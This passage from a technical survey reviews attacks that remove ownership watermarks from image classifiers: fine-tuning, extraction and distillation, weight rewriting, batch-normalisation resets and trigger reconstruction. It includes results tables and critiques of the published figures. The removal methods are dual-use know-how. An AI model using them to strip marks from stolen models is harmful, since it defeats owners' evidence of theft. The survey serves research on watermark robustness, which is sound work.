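Ngo, Heng and colleagues later compared five schemes, including these two and that of Adi and colleagues, in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025). They fine-tuned each on 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, which they had kept out of the original training. All five watermarks weakened, and none was consistently the strongest across trigger types and learning rates.

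Entangled marks rely on a different defence, in which the owner trains the model to process trigger images and ordinary images in similar ways, so that erasing the mark should damage the real task. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Class-feature Watermark* that eight existing removal methods failed against such marks. They then designed a fine-tuning attack that disturbs the regions around ordinary images where triggers are likely to lie. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, it reduced one entangled mark by 91% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Their replacement mark treats a varied set of unrelated pictures as a separate class, and at least 70% of it survived the same attack.

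Other recent marks have done well in their designers' tests. *ComMark* (2025) reports that 98.10% of its mark remained after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a mark with a theoretical guarantee, but notes that most existing marks can still be removed under some fine-tuning settings. Higher learning rates have often overturned such results, so independent tests matter more than further high figures from designers.

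Ngo and colleagues also found that the owner's training set can help recover a watermark. After fine-tuning had weakened the marks, they retrained the models on the original training images, without any trigger images, and some marks came back, a few of them completely. Recovery was most reliable after fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate and often failed at higher ones. They argue that gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights close enough to their old values for retraining on the original data to move them back toward those values. To use this as evidence, the owner would need permission to retrain the suspect model, or a neutral party to do it.

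Ngo and colleagues mixed original training images into the fine-tuning data. This slowed the loss of some watermarks in one type of network, though not in another. An attacker therefore doesn't need the owner's exact images, and in some cases would remove the watermark faster with different images of the same kind.

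## Training a new model on the marked model's answers

Instead of fine-tuning a copy of the owner's network, an attacker can train a new network to imitate it, which researchers call model extraction. The attacker collects inputs, records the marked model's answer to each and trains the new network to give the same answers. The inputs don't include the trigger images, so the attacker never trains the new network on the mark directly. The attacker may not need the stolen weights, because a public service that runs the marked model also supplies its answers.

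Retraining starts the new network from random weights, while transfer learning starts it from a free model that someone else trained for another task. Distillation, which researchers developed to compress large networks, trains a smaller network on a softened version of the marked model's answers.

### Why the mark usually stays behind

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, give a simple argument for why extraction should work. If the marked model labels every real photograph correctly, its labels are the same ones a careful human would have supplied, so a network trained on them is no different from one trained on clean data. The new network can therefore learn the mark only from the marked model's mistakes.

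When researchers copied marked models at different stages of training, the copies of less accurate models retained more of the mark. In one case, the trigger images made up 10% of the training data and all had the same label, so that class accounted for about a fifth of the data. A half-trained model assigned images to that class too often, and its copies did the same.

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) argue in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* that a network first learns the general patterns in real data and only later memorises arbitrary pairings, such as trigger images and their labels. On their account, the mark therefore occupies parts of the network that contribute almost nothing to the real task. Distillation passes on only what affects the answers to real inputs, so the mark is lost. White-box marks disappear because the new network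 has its own weights, often in a shape that the owner's key doesn't fit.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the owner trained on 80% of the images plus 1,000 random pictures with random labels. The attacker had the other 20%, or 10,000 labelled images. Distillation left at most 3% of the mark, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. The distilled networks were 80% to 82% accurate, compared with 83% for the marked model. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 images left the whole mark in place, though gentle settings may explain part of that difference, as they did in other early fine-tuning tests.

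### What the full probabilities give away

The argument of Shafieinejad and colleagues applies to hard labels, which name only the model's top choice. Many services also return a soft label, the probability of every class. A network computes these probabilities from a raw score *z* for each class:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1, but distillation uses a higher value to spread the probabilities out. If the scores for dog, cat and truck are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 47%, 32% and 21% at a temperature of 5. The top choice is the same, but the new network can learn much more from the second set of probabilities about how the marked model ranks the alternatives.

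That extra information can include traces of the mark. Suppose the owner has trained a model to answer "automobile" whenever a certain texture covers the picture. A photograph of a dog on rough gravel might raise the probability of "automobile" from 1% to 3%. This change appears only in the soft label, since the hard label is still "dog". Thousands of such small changes could teach the new network part of the response, which would explain why Chen and colleagues had more success with hard labels in REFIT.

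Yang and colleagues turned this leak into a defence, which they call ingrain. The owner first trains a separate network, *G*, on nothing but the trigger pictures. The owner then trains the real model, *F*, to give correct labels and also to resemble *G* in its softened answers to ordinary images:

*L* = average over training images *x* of [*L*(*F*(*x*), correct label) + λ*L*(*F*ᴛ(*x*), *G*(*x*))].

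*F*ᴛ denotes the model's answers at a raised temperature, and λ sets the weight given to the resemblance. Because every ordinary answer now contains a little of what *G* learned, an attacker who distils the model on ordinary images also copies some of the mark.

With λ at 8, the highest value Yang and colleagues tried, 18% of the mark survived distillation on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy of the owner's model fell to 71%. With λ at 1, the owner's model kept 81% accuracy, two points below a model with the ordinary mark, and 9% of the mark survived. With 1,000 triggers, that 9% means about 179 matches where guessing would give 100, a result that almost never happens by chance. Judged by a decision threshold, the defence therefore did better than its percentages suggest. Its weakness is that it relies on soft labels. The attackers tested used the full probabilities, and one who kept only the top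 labels would probably pick up less of the mark.

### Eleven marks and three families of attack

In the broadest test of extraction, Lukas and colleagues ran a large set of removal methods against eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Four of the schemes use triggers that don't depend on the trained model: the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, and three sets by Zhang and colleagues (photographs with a white square, photographs with added noise, and unrelated images). In three others, the owner uses a trained model to design the triggers. These include altered photographs near a class boundary and the entangled marks discussed below. Three are white-box marks, including one by Uchida and colleagues.

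Unlike the others, the eleventh, DAWN, has the owner's service give wrong answers to a small share of queries and record which ones, so a model trained on the answers also learns the owner's triggers. An attacker can counter this by submitting several slightly altered versions of each picture and averaging the answers, since the service is unlikely to give wrong answers for all of them.

The attacks fall into three groups. Input preprocessing blurs, compresses or otherwise alters each picture before the stolen model receives it. Model modification changes the stolen model's weights, for example by fine-tuning them or deleting some. Model extraction trains a replacement model on the stolen model's answers.

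Both the owner and the attacker can adjust their methods, so Lukas and colleagues treated the contest between them as a game. An attack scores zero if it fails and otherwise scores the surrogate's test accuracy. The owner chooses the settings that minimise the attacker's best score, and the attacker then chooses the settings that score highest against them. This stops a scheme from failing merely because someone configured it badly. The approach also assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, who knows which settings work against the scheme.

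No scheme survived every attack. Preprocessing often weakened a mark without removing it. Modification removed all the marks on CIFAR-10 and all but the entangled one on ImageNet. Extraction attacks were the most effective overall. The best of them, transfer learning, failed on ImageNet only against the noise mark and one of the marks based on altered photographs. Lukas and colleagues removed all eleven marks on both datasets by combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which blends each answer with an equal probability for every class. The best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most three on ImageNet.

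The two families did not have the same data, however. Attackers who modified a stolen model received a third of the training set. Those who trained a replacement received all of it, without labels, because Lukas and colleagues found that extraction needs a great deal of data to produce an accurate model. (Lu and colleagues describe the combined attack as having used a third of the training data, which doesn't match this account.)

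The owner had also trained on these images. A network usually labels its training images more accurately than new ones, so the attacker received answers close to the true labels. The results therefore describe an attacker who has the owner's private training images and lacks only the labels. An attacker with new images of the same kind would probably do somewhat worse.

### How many images a replacement needs

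Lukas and colleagues then varied the number of images. On CIFAR-10, where the marked models had an accuracy of 94.2%, retraining needed at least about 20,000 images to succeed, while transfer learning needed only about 5,000. On ImageNet, where the marked models reached 75.5%, both methods needed at least 500,000. Transfer learning had an advantage there only below about 250,000 images, too few for either method to succeed. Above that number, it saved only computation, which cost $10 compared with $43 for training.

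Retraining takes similar shares of two datasets of very different sizes, 40% of CIFAR-10 and 39% of ImageNet. The from-scratch baselines of Chen and colleagues showed that an honest competitor needs about as much data on CIFAR-10, so a thief who retrains saves little more than the cost of labelling 20,000 small pictures. These marks are therefore nearly persistent against retraining in terms of data.

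Transfer learning reduces the number of images needed because the free model already recognises edges, textures and common shapes. Lukas and colleagues started from a network that Google had trained on Open Images, a collection of several million photographs. A better starting model should reduce the number further. They point to earlier work that adapted models trained on up to 300 million images to ImageNet with about ten examples per class, or 10,000 images instead of 500,000. The 500,000 figure therefore depends as much on the free models of the time as on ImageNet, and the number needed has probably fallen since. But a competitor with 10,000 labelled images could adapt the same free model without stealing answers, so the stolen answers again save mainly the labelling.

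Lu and colleagues tested how having less data affects an attacker by training replacement models on different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set, against three kinds of watermark. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy, then rescaled watermark accuracy. A watermark counts as removed if its rescaled accuracy is below 50%.

| Share of training set | Noise over the image | Photographs near a class boundary | Entangled mark |
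|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | 94.1% / 100% | 93.0% / 100% | 94.0% / 100% |
| 2% | 46.5% / 24.6% | 48.0% / 44.9% | 48.8% / 56.5% |
| 5% | 62.1% / 88.7% | 63.5% / 46.2% | 58.7% / 55.0% |
| 10% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 71.8% / 46.8% | 70.1% / 48.2% |
| 33% | 86.3% / 81.1% | 86.7% / 45.5% | 81.8% / 60.2% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the amount of data. The replacement misclassifies more than half of the test pictures when trained on 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images, and more than a quarter when trained on 10%. More computation is unlikely to fix this, because 1,000 small photographs don't contain enough information to train a good classifier from random weights. None of the twelve replacements meets the five-point standard, and only one meets the looser standard of losing the mark while keeping 90% of the original accuracy. That one was trained on a third of the data against the boundary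 mark.

The noise mark disappears at 2% of the data, returns at 5%, disappears again at 10% and returns at 33%. More data is unlikely to erase and restore a mark by turns, so these changes are probably due to chance. All the noise triggers share one pattern and one label, so a network tends to classify them alike, and small differences between training runs can move most of them into or out of the owner's class together. Unmarked models vary in the same way and sometimes match many of the noise triggers by accident, so Lukas and colleagues had to set the CIFAR-10 threshold for this mark at 49%, compared with 7% for a white square. A single run at each data size is therefore weak evidence of whether extraction removes the noise mark.

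The same experiment includes a version of the combined attack, and its results are hard to reconcile with the figure of 5,000 images for transfer learning. With 10% of the training set, also 5,000 images, the combined attack reached only 65.6% against the noise mark, compared with 72.4% for plain retraining. A pretrained starting model should help most when images are scarce, so Lu and colleagues probably used a weaker one than Google's, or none. The number of images an attacker needs depends heavily on the starting model.

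### Whether unrelated images will do

All these attackers had images of the right kind. Knockoff Nets, a method by Orekondy and colleagues, is meant to work without them. The attacker sends the marked model a large collection of unrelated photographs and trains a new network on the answers. Lukas and colleagues tested it with up to 1.7 million photographs from Open Images, more than the whole ImageNet training set.

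On ImageNet, the attack never produced an accurate surrogate, so whether the marks survived there didn't matter. On CIFAR-10, it produced usable models, but all seven black-box marks tested survived. Only the three white-box marks disappeared, as expected, since the new network has its own weights.

Two other studies seem to show that an attacker doesn't need images of the right kind. Shafieinejad and colleagues report removing marks with only public, unlabelled data, and Chen and colleagues removed them with only unrelated photographs.

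The first disagreement stems from the word "public". For the CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments (MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits), Shafieinejad and colleagues split the standard training set in half between the owner and the attacker. The attacker therefore had 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, as many as the owner and from the same source. For CIFAR-100, they let the two sets overlap because a clean split would have lowered accuracy by about ten points. The attacker did not have the labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues say their method differs from Knockoff Nets in using images similar to the training data and only the marked model's top label for each.

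Their replacement models lost between 2.4 and 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two of the three marks fell below the 10% that guessing would produce. But even with as many images of the right kind as the owner had, 20% of the abstract-picture mark remained, twice their own target for full removal.

In REFIT, Chen and colleagues started training from the stolen weights, so the outside pictures only had to preserve what those weights already contained. The same kind of pictures and labels produced a poor model when training started from random weights. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

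| Attack | Starting weights | Attacker's images | Outcome on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | Random | Unrelated photographs | Usable models, but all seven black-box marks survived |
| Copying from top labels (2019) | Random | The other half of CIFAR-10 | Two of three marks gone, 2.4 to 3.7 points lost |
| REFIT, outside images only | Stolen | Photographs from other collections | All four marks gone, 0.3 to 3.2 points lost |

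An attacker can therefore succeed with only the stolen weights or only images of the right kind, but these experiments include no successful attack with neither. Keeping the training set private is thus considerably more useful as protection for a model behind a public service whose weights nobody has copied.

Shafieinejad and colleagues also show how much time an attacker saves by having the weights. Their second attack starts from the stolen network, penalises large weights until the mark fades, and then restores accuracy by fine-tuning on images the marked model labelled. On CIFAR-10 this took 20 to 33 minutes, compared with 158 to 244 minutes to train a replacement of equal accuracy. However, they decided when to stop the first stage by checking whether the mark remained, which a real attacker couldn't do without the trigger set.

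It is less obvious why marks survived Knockoff Nets, since the attacker's photographs didn't include the triggers. Part of the answer may be that a photograph of a chair has no correct label for a model that classifies only animals and vehicles. The model can't answer accurately, so accuracy can't conceal the mark, and its answers reflect its peculiarities, including the mark. Unrelated photographs may also resemble the triggers more than ordinary training images do. Lu and colleagues give a similar reason why their removal method, when used with transfer data on CIFAR-10, failed only against abstract pictures.

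Soft labels may also help a mark survive. In the setting of Lukas and colleagues, the marked model returns its full probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately kept only the top label. Retraining on full probabilities still removed most marks when the images came from the right domain, so soft labels alone don't preserve most marks, but they may do so when combined with unrelated images. Running Knockoff Nets with only the top labels would test this, but Lukas and colleagues don't report such a run.

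### Entangled watermarks

If marks disappear in extraction because they are separate from the real task, an owner can try to remove the separation. Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot designed entangled watermarks to do this. As Lukas and colleagues describe the method, the owner picks two classes that the network already treats as similar, adds a small pattern to images of one and labels them as the other. In their ImageNet tests, they added a small square to images of tiger sharks and labelled them as hammerheads.

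The owner then adds a term to the training loss that measures how entangled the two groups are in the network's internal representations. The groups are entangled when the average distance between members of different groups is smaller than the average distance within each group. Training moves the representations of the marked tiger sharks in among those of the real hammerheads, so that the network uses much the same features for both. A new network that learns to recognise hammerheads from the model's answers should then also learn the response to the square.

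In tests by Lukas and colleagues, the entangled mark survived plain retraining on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the replacement model had the same architecture. It was also the only mark to withstand every modification attack on ImageNet. Embedding it there took longer than embedding any other mark, but still less than 2% of the training time. The mark may also harm the model in a way that is easy to miss. The marked model sometimes lost all ability to recognize one class, which lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet by only about 0.1 points.

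Changing the replacement's architecture removed the mark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Transfer learning removed it on both. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark is in the network's low-level features, the simple patterns that its early layers detect. A network that starts from random weights develops these features by imitating the marked model, while one that starts from a free model already has its own. Removing the entangled mark lowered accuracy on ImageNet by three points, the largest drop for any scheme but within the five-point limit. An owner whose weights have been stolen also faces the fine-tuning attack of Xiao and colleagues.

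The defence does better against an attacker who has little data and only the model's answers. In tests by Lu and colleagues, plain retraining on a third of CIFAR-10 left a rescaled watermark accuracy of 60.2%, so the new model still gave the owner's answer to about a quarter of the triggers, compared with a threshold of roughly 5%. The combined attack on the same images lowered the rescaled accuracy to 47.6%, just below the threshold, but the resulting model was 78.9% accurate, fifteen points below the original.

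## Removal with no outside data: rewriting weights and reconstructing triggers

Some removal methods need only a copy of the model's weights, which contain both the watermark and everything the network learned from its training data. Against a white-box watermark, the attacker can rewrite the weights so that the owner's check fails. Against a black-box watermark, the attacker can use the model to reconstruct images that resemble the secret triggers, then train the model to produce different outputs for them.

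### Different weights, same function

The check for a white-box watermark reads the weights at certain positions in the model. But many different sets of weights compute the same function, so an attacker can change the weights it reads without changing any of the model's outputs.

Take a small network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the products. It then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The output combines the two results using the neurons' outgoing weights:

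A = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂), B = ReLU(*x*₁ + 3*x*₂), output = 3A − 2B.

For inputs of 3 and 1, A is 5, B is 6 and the output is 3. None of the changes in the table alters the output for these or any other inputs.

| Change | New weights | Output for inputs 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3×5 − 2×6 = 3 |
| Reorder the neurons | B comes before A | −2×6 + 3×5 = 3 |
| Rescale A | Incoming weights 4 and −2, outgoing weight 1.5 | 1.5×10 − 2×6 = 3 |
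| Add two dummy neurons | Both compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), with outgoing weights 5 and −5 | 3×5 − 2×6 + 5×2 − 5×2 = 3 |
| Split B into two copies | Outgoing weights −3 and 1 | 3×5 − 3×6 + 1×6 = 3 |

Rescaling works because multiplying a sum by any positive factor multiplies its ReLU by the same factor. The dummy neurons cancel each other out, and the two copies of B together contribute what B did alone.

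Suppose the owner reads one bit by multiplying the four incoming weights, in order, by a secret row of 1, −1, −1 and 1 and adding the results. The original weights 2, −1, 1 and 3 give 2 + 1 − 1 + 3 = 5, so the bit is 1. Putting neuron B first changes the order to 1, 3, 2 and −1, which gives 1 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −5, so the bit becomes 0. Adding two dummy neurons makes the list eight numbers long, so the four-number secret row no longer fits it.

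Uchida and colleagues average the filters of the marked layer, which protects their mark only when an attacker reorders those filters. If the attacker reorders the neurons in the previous layer instead, the numbers within every filter change order, and so do the numbers in the average.

### Nine watermarks after rewriting

In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) used such changes to attack nine published white-box schemes, including that of Uchida and colleagues. The marked models were mostly image classifiers, plus an image generator and a captioning network. The attack added dummy neurons to every layer, then rescaled and shuffled them to make them hard to pick out. It used no data or training and did not depend on which scheme the owner had chosen.

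Yan and colleagues prove that their dummy neurons leave every output unchanged, so every model performed exactly as well after they were added as before. The classifier with Uchida and colleagues' watermark, for example, stayed at 91.55% accuracy.

Eight of the nine checks could no longer run because they required layers of a particular size. Yan and colleagues therefore gave the owner a simple repair that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer fits. Even with this repair, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons usually pushed the share of wrong bits past the decision threshold. One scheme stored the message "this is my signature". After the attack increased the number of neurons by half, 51% of the message's bits were wrong, about what random guessing would produce.

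One watermark, stored in the pattern of connections that a compressed network keeps, did better. Yan and colleagues say it would be more robust than the others if its check handled changes in layer size properly.

### Restoring a standard form

This attack hides a watermark without destroying it, so an owner can try to reverse the changes. One approach is to put the network into a standard form. The owner rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a fixed overall size, merges neurons whose incoming weights are then identical, and deletes any whose outgoing weights are zero. In the small network, the dummy neurons' outgoing weights of 5 and −5 add to zero when the neurons are merged, so the owner can delete the merged neuron. Merging the copies of B restores its outgoing weight of −2.

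Yan and colleagues tried this on all nine schemes. It removed every dummy neuron, but none of the watermarks became readable. The standard form shows that A's incoming weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, but a watermark may depend on their original values, which could have been 2 and −1 or 4 and −2.

Yan and colleagues say that an owner who still has the original model can compare it with the suspect model to recover the order and scale of the neurons, and thus the watermark, but they did not measure how well this works. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) points out that the original is usually available in white-box disputes. Its recovery method, CANON, identifies the redundant neurons and reverses the attacker's changes, even when those changes are coordinated across the whole network. If the owner can match thousands of neurons in the suspect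 model to neurons in the original, that match may be good evidence of copying even without a watermark.

Another option is to read a quantity that rewriting cannot change. In the small network, one such quantity is the sum of each neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight: 3 × (2, −1) − 2 × (1, 3) = (4, −9). Every row of the table gives the same result.

Several recent methods for recognising copied language models use this idea. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares models by properties of products of their weight matrices, which reordering and rescaling leave unchanged. *SELF* (2025) offers a fingerprint with a similar aim, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to a watermark. The quantity must be chosen carefully, because language models allow more kinds of rewriting than the small network does. *Independence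 Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six, including rotations of the model's internal representations, and reports a test for copying that withstands all of them.

Keeping the training data secret does not protect a white-box watermark from rewriting, because the attacker needs only arithmetic on the stolen weights. The owner's best protection is an original copy of the model to compare with the stolen one, or a watermark designed to survive rewriting.

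### Erasing marks from normalisation layers

A more recent attack destroys the watermark itself, still without outside data. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026), in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. White-box watermarks for such models often use the batch normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through a network within a steady range. For each channel, or stream of values, the layer computes

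output = γ(*a* − μ)/σ + β.

Here *a* is the incoming value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer recorded during training. Training also sets γ and β, and the owner writes the watermark into the γ values. In an unmarked network the γ values nearly always stay positive, so negative ones suggest a watermark.

The attack resets all the γ values in a layer to a single value, calculated from the recorded statistics, which erases the differences that carried the message. This also impairs the model's performance on its main task. To restore it, the attacker uses the network to generate substitute training images and adjusts only the normalisation layers on them.

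Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested two schemes on models trained by 20 participants. For comparison, they let a participant adjust the same layers on their own share of the real data, without the reset. Each cell shows test accuracy, then the share of watermark bits the owner could still read. Guessing would get about 50% of the bits right.

| Scheme and task | Marked model | Adjusted on one participant's data | Data-free attack |
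|---|---|---|---|
| FedIPR, CIFAR-10 | 89.9% / 96% | 83.8% / 66% | 88.2% / 52% |
| FedIPR, CIFAR-100 | 71.7% / 94% | 61.3% / 64% | 70.0% / 50% |
| FedTracker, CIFAR-10 | 89.6% / 97% | 86.5% / 76% | 87.6% / 49% |
| FedTracker, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% / 97% | 66.9% / 70% | 72.5% / 50% |

The data-free attack reduced all four marks to about chance and lowered accuracy by two points or less. It did better than the attack with real data on both measures. A participant could still combine the reset with real images, which might well preserve more accuracy than generated ones.

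### Early attempts to reconstruct triggers

Rewriting a model's weights without changing its function can't remove a black-box watermark, because the owner checks the model's answers to trigger images. The attacker has to change those answers without knowing what the images are.

A starting point was Neural Cleanse, a method from research on malicious backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign real images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the model probably has a backdoor leading to that class.

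*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) adapted this defence to remove watermarks. The attacker adds the reconstructed pattern to ordinary images and finds the neurons that respond much more strongly with the pattern than without it. The attacker then resets those neurons and retrains the model on images that carry the pattern but keep their correct labels.

Aiken and colleagues removed three kinds of mark from CIFAR-10 models using only 0.6% as many images as the training set, about 36 per class, and accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.9 points. They used 10.8% against the mark of Adi and colleagues, which relies on abstract pictures. Accuracy then fell by about three points when the owner had added the mark to a finished model and by seven when the mark had been there from the start of training. One image per class was not enough to remove the mark from a CIFAR-10 model.

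The laundering method did worse in an independent test by Lu and colleagues. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it removed only one of ten watermarks, a piece of text printed on photographs. The abstract-picture mark survived, perhaps because the attacker had less than a fifth of the data that Aiken and colleagues had used against it. But a noise mark also survived, although Aiken and colleagues had removed one of that kind with fewer images.

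In *Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2021) searched for the trigger pattern with two networks trained against each other. One alters images to mislead the marked model, and the other is trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. The attacker then fine-tunes the marked model on correctly labeled images that carry the recovered pattern.

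The accuracy of the cleaned models depended heavily on the amount of training data used. The marked CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of about 86%. The cleaned models reached about 84% with 10% of the training set, about 81% with 5%, and only 66% to 68% with 2%, or 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues tested only two triggers, a white square and the word "TEST", both placed in the corner of the picture and assigned to a fixed class.

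Both methods search for a pattern that changes the model's answer when added to real photographs. They therefore work better on triggers made with stickers or printed text than on a set of unrelated pictures, each with its own label. The attacker also needs real photographs to begin the search.

### Neural Dehydration: reconstructing and unlearning

Neural Dehydration, Lu and colleagues' method, reconstructs whole images from the model. It relies on the fact that owners make black-box watermarks durable by showing the model the trigger images repeatedly, and images memorised this way are easier to reconstruct.

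The attacker starts with random pixels and gradually changes them to lower a cost:

cost(*x*) = *L*(*M*(*x*), *c*) + *R*(*x*).

*L* is low when the marked model *M* assigns image *x* to class *c*. *R* is low when the image is reasonably smooth and produces activations like those recorded in the batch normalisation layers. These records cover all the training images, including the triggers, so matching them draws the reconstruction towards the training data. The attacker repeats the process for every class.

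The resulting images are crude, but they often share features with the real triggers. For an entangled watermark they contained white patches like the owner's squares, and for the abstract pictures they contained coloured fringes. Lu and colleagues also tried a reconstruction method designed for realism. It made more convincing frogs, but the attack was less effective. Unlearning those images hardly affected the entangled mark, which kept a rescaled watermark accuracy of 99%, compared with 48% for their own method.

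Unlearning means training the model to stop giving the answers it learned for certain images. If the attacker unlearns every reconstruction, the model also gets worse at its real task, because the reconstructions mix features of triggers with features of ordinary images. Lu and colleagues reduce this damage in two ways.

The attacker first tests whether the watermark assigns all its triggers to one class. A model with a fixed-class watermark was trained on more examples of that class, and more varied ones, so noise should change its predictions for that class less often. The attacker adds random noise to the reconstructed images and to the model's weights, then measures how often each class keeps its label. If one class keeps its label clearly more often than the others, the attacker makes the model unlearn only the reconstructions from that class.

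They then separate the reconstructions within each class. Images that strongly activate the neurons most typical of the class stand in for ordinary examples, and the rest stand in for triggers. For a fixed-class mark with target class *c*, the attacker trains the model to lower

*L*(real images, correct labels) + *L*(ordinary stand-ins, *c*) + *L*(trigger stand-ins, other classes).

An attacker with no real images leaves out the first term. The ordinary stand-ins still give the model some examples to get right, although they all come from one class.

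For marks with varied labels, ordinary and trigger images are harder to separate, and keeping the ordinary stand-ins might preserve the mark. Lu and colleagues therefore leave the stand-ins out and use only real images to maintain the model's accuracy. The data-free version has no real images, so they tested it only on fixed-class marks.

### How much accuracy the data buys

Lu and colleagues tested ten watermarks on CIFAR-10, five with a fixed class and five without. The attacker had 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, or no images. The table gives test accuracy after the attack and, in brackets, the points lost.

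| Trigger images | Marked model | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 2,000 CIFAR-100 images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One fixed class* | | | | |
| Printed text | 93.8% | 93.1% (0.7) | 92.5% (1.3) | 89.8% (4.0) |
| Added noise | 94.1% | 93.1% (1.0) | 92.3% (1.8) | 88.6% (5.5) |
| Pictures from another collection | 93.7% | 92.7% (1.0) | 92.7% (1.0) | 88.8% (4.9) |
| Pixels set to extreme values | 93.3% | 91.4% (1.9) | 90.1% (3.2) | 90.0% (3.3) |
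| Entangled squares | 94.0% | 93.3% (0.7) | 92.6% (1.4) | 90.7% (3.3) |
| *Various classes* | | | | |
| Abstract pictures | 93.9% | 86.0% (7.9) | 80.4% (13.5), mark survived | not tested |
| Photographs near a class boundary | 93.0% | 88.1% (4.9) | 86.2% (6.8) | not tested |
| Photographs with wrong labels | 92.9% | 88.2% (4.7) | 83.5% (9.4) | not tested |
| Hidden logo | 91.2% | 90.1% (1.1) | 88.8% (2.4) | not tested |
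| Pixels altered by a signature | 94.0% | 88.5% (5.5) | 87.0% (7.0) | not tested |

Lu and colleagues report removing all ten marks with CIFAR-10 images, nine with CIFAR-100 images, and all five that they tested with no images. The nine should strictly be eight, because their standard requires a model to keep 90% of its accuracy and the one marked with wrongly labelled photographs kept only 89.9%.

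Under the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues, the counts fall to eight of ten, six of ten and four of five. Real data therefore still helps, even though the attacker can often remove the mark without it. For the five fixed-class marks, the loss averaged 1.1 points with CIFAR-10 images, 1.7 with CIFAR-100 images and 4.2 with no images. For the other five, it averaged 4.8 points with CIFAR-10 images and 7.8 with CIFAR-100 images.

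Most of this accuracy comes from the stolen weights. Replacement models trained on the marked model's outputs for 1,000 images were less than 50% accurate, whereas the data-free attack kept every model above 88%. Keeping the training set private therefore gives the owner of a marked CIFAR-10 classifier with a fixed-class trigger little protection once the weights are stolen.

Some of these results are only just below the decision threshold. In the CIFAR-100 column, the attack on the wrongly labelled photographs left about 13 of 100 trigger answers in place, and one more would have put the model over the threshold. The same is true of the signature mark, and the entangled mark was similarly close to its own, lower threshold.

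Pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero, gets around the one data-free failure under the stricter limit. It removed the noise mark without any data and left the model at 90.7% accuracy, a loss of 3.4 points. An attacker could therefore have removed all five fixed-class marks within the limit by choosing the better method for each. Without the trigger set, however, the attacker would not know which method had worked.

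Lu and colleagues also tried larger amounts of real data on three of the marks. For the mark near a class boundary, accuracy rose from 88.1% with 2% of the training set to 91.2% with 10% and 92.8% with a third, but with a third, slightly too much of the mark remained for it to count as removed. For the noise and entangled marks, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, because with 2% of the training set it was already close to the marked model's accuracy.

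### Harder tasks and untested marks

Lu and colleagues describe their results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 as similar to those on CIFAR-10, but their CIFAR-100 figures don't support this. The next table gives the number of marks removed under their own 90% standard.

| Task | 1,000 images of the right kind | 2,000 images of another kind | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
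| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 5 |

Part of the difference comes from the decision thresholds. An unmarked model with 100 classes rarely gives a trigger's assigned answer by chance, so a copy can be identified even if it keeps only a few of those answers. After the data-free attack on CIFAR-100, the printed-text mark kept only about 4% of its answers, which was still above the 2.4% threshold. Low thresholds also explain several cases on MNIST where an attack narrowly failed to remove the mark.

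Other marks clearly survived on CIFAR-100. Without data, about a fifth of the entangled mark's answers remained, and accuracy fell by ten points. With 1,000 real images, about a fifth of the abstract-picture mark remained, and accuracy fell by almost eleven points. That is only ten images per class, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues did not test larger amounts on CIFAR-100.

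The MNIST network has no batch normalisation layers, yet the data-free attack removed all five watermarks from it. An owner can't count on leaving those layers out to block the attack, at least on a task as easy as recognising digits.

The images in these experiments were at most 32 × 32 pixels, and Lu and colleagues did not attack a model trained on ImageNet. Reconstructing triggers class by class would take far more computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes than for ten. Lu and colleagues suggest running the work in parallel, stopping early or reconstructing several classes together. It is unknown whether crude reconstructions of larger photographs would be good enough. There is also no data-free result for the five watermarks with various labels, which include the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues.

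### Defences and their cost

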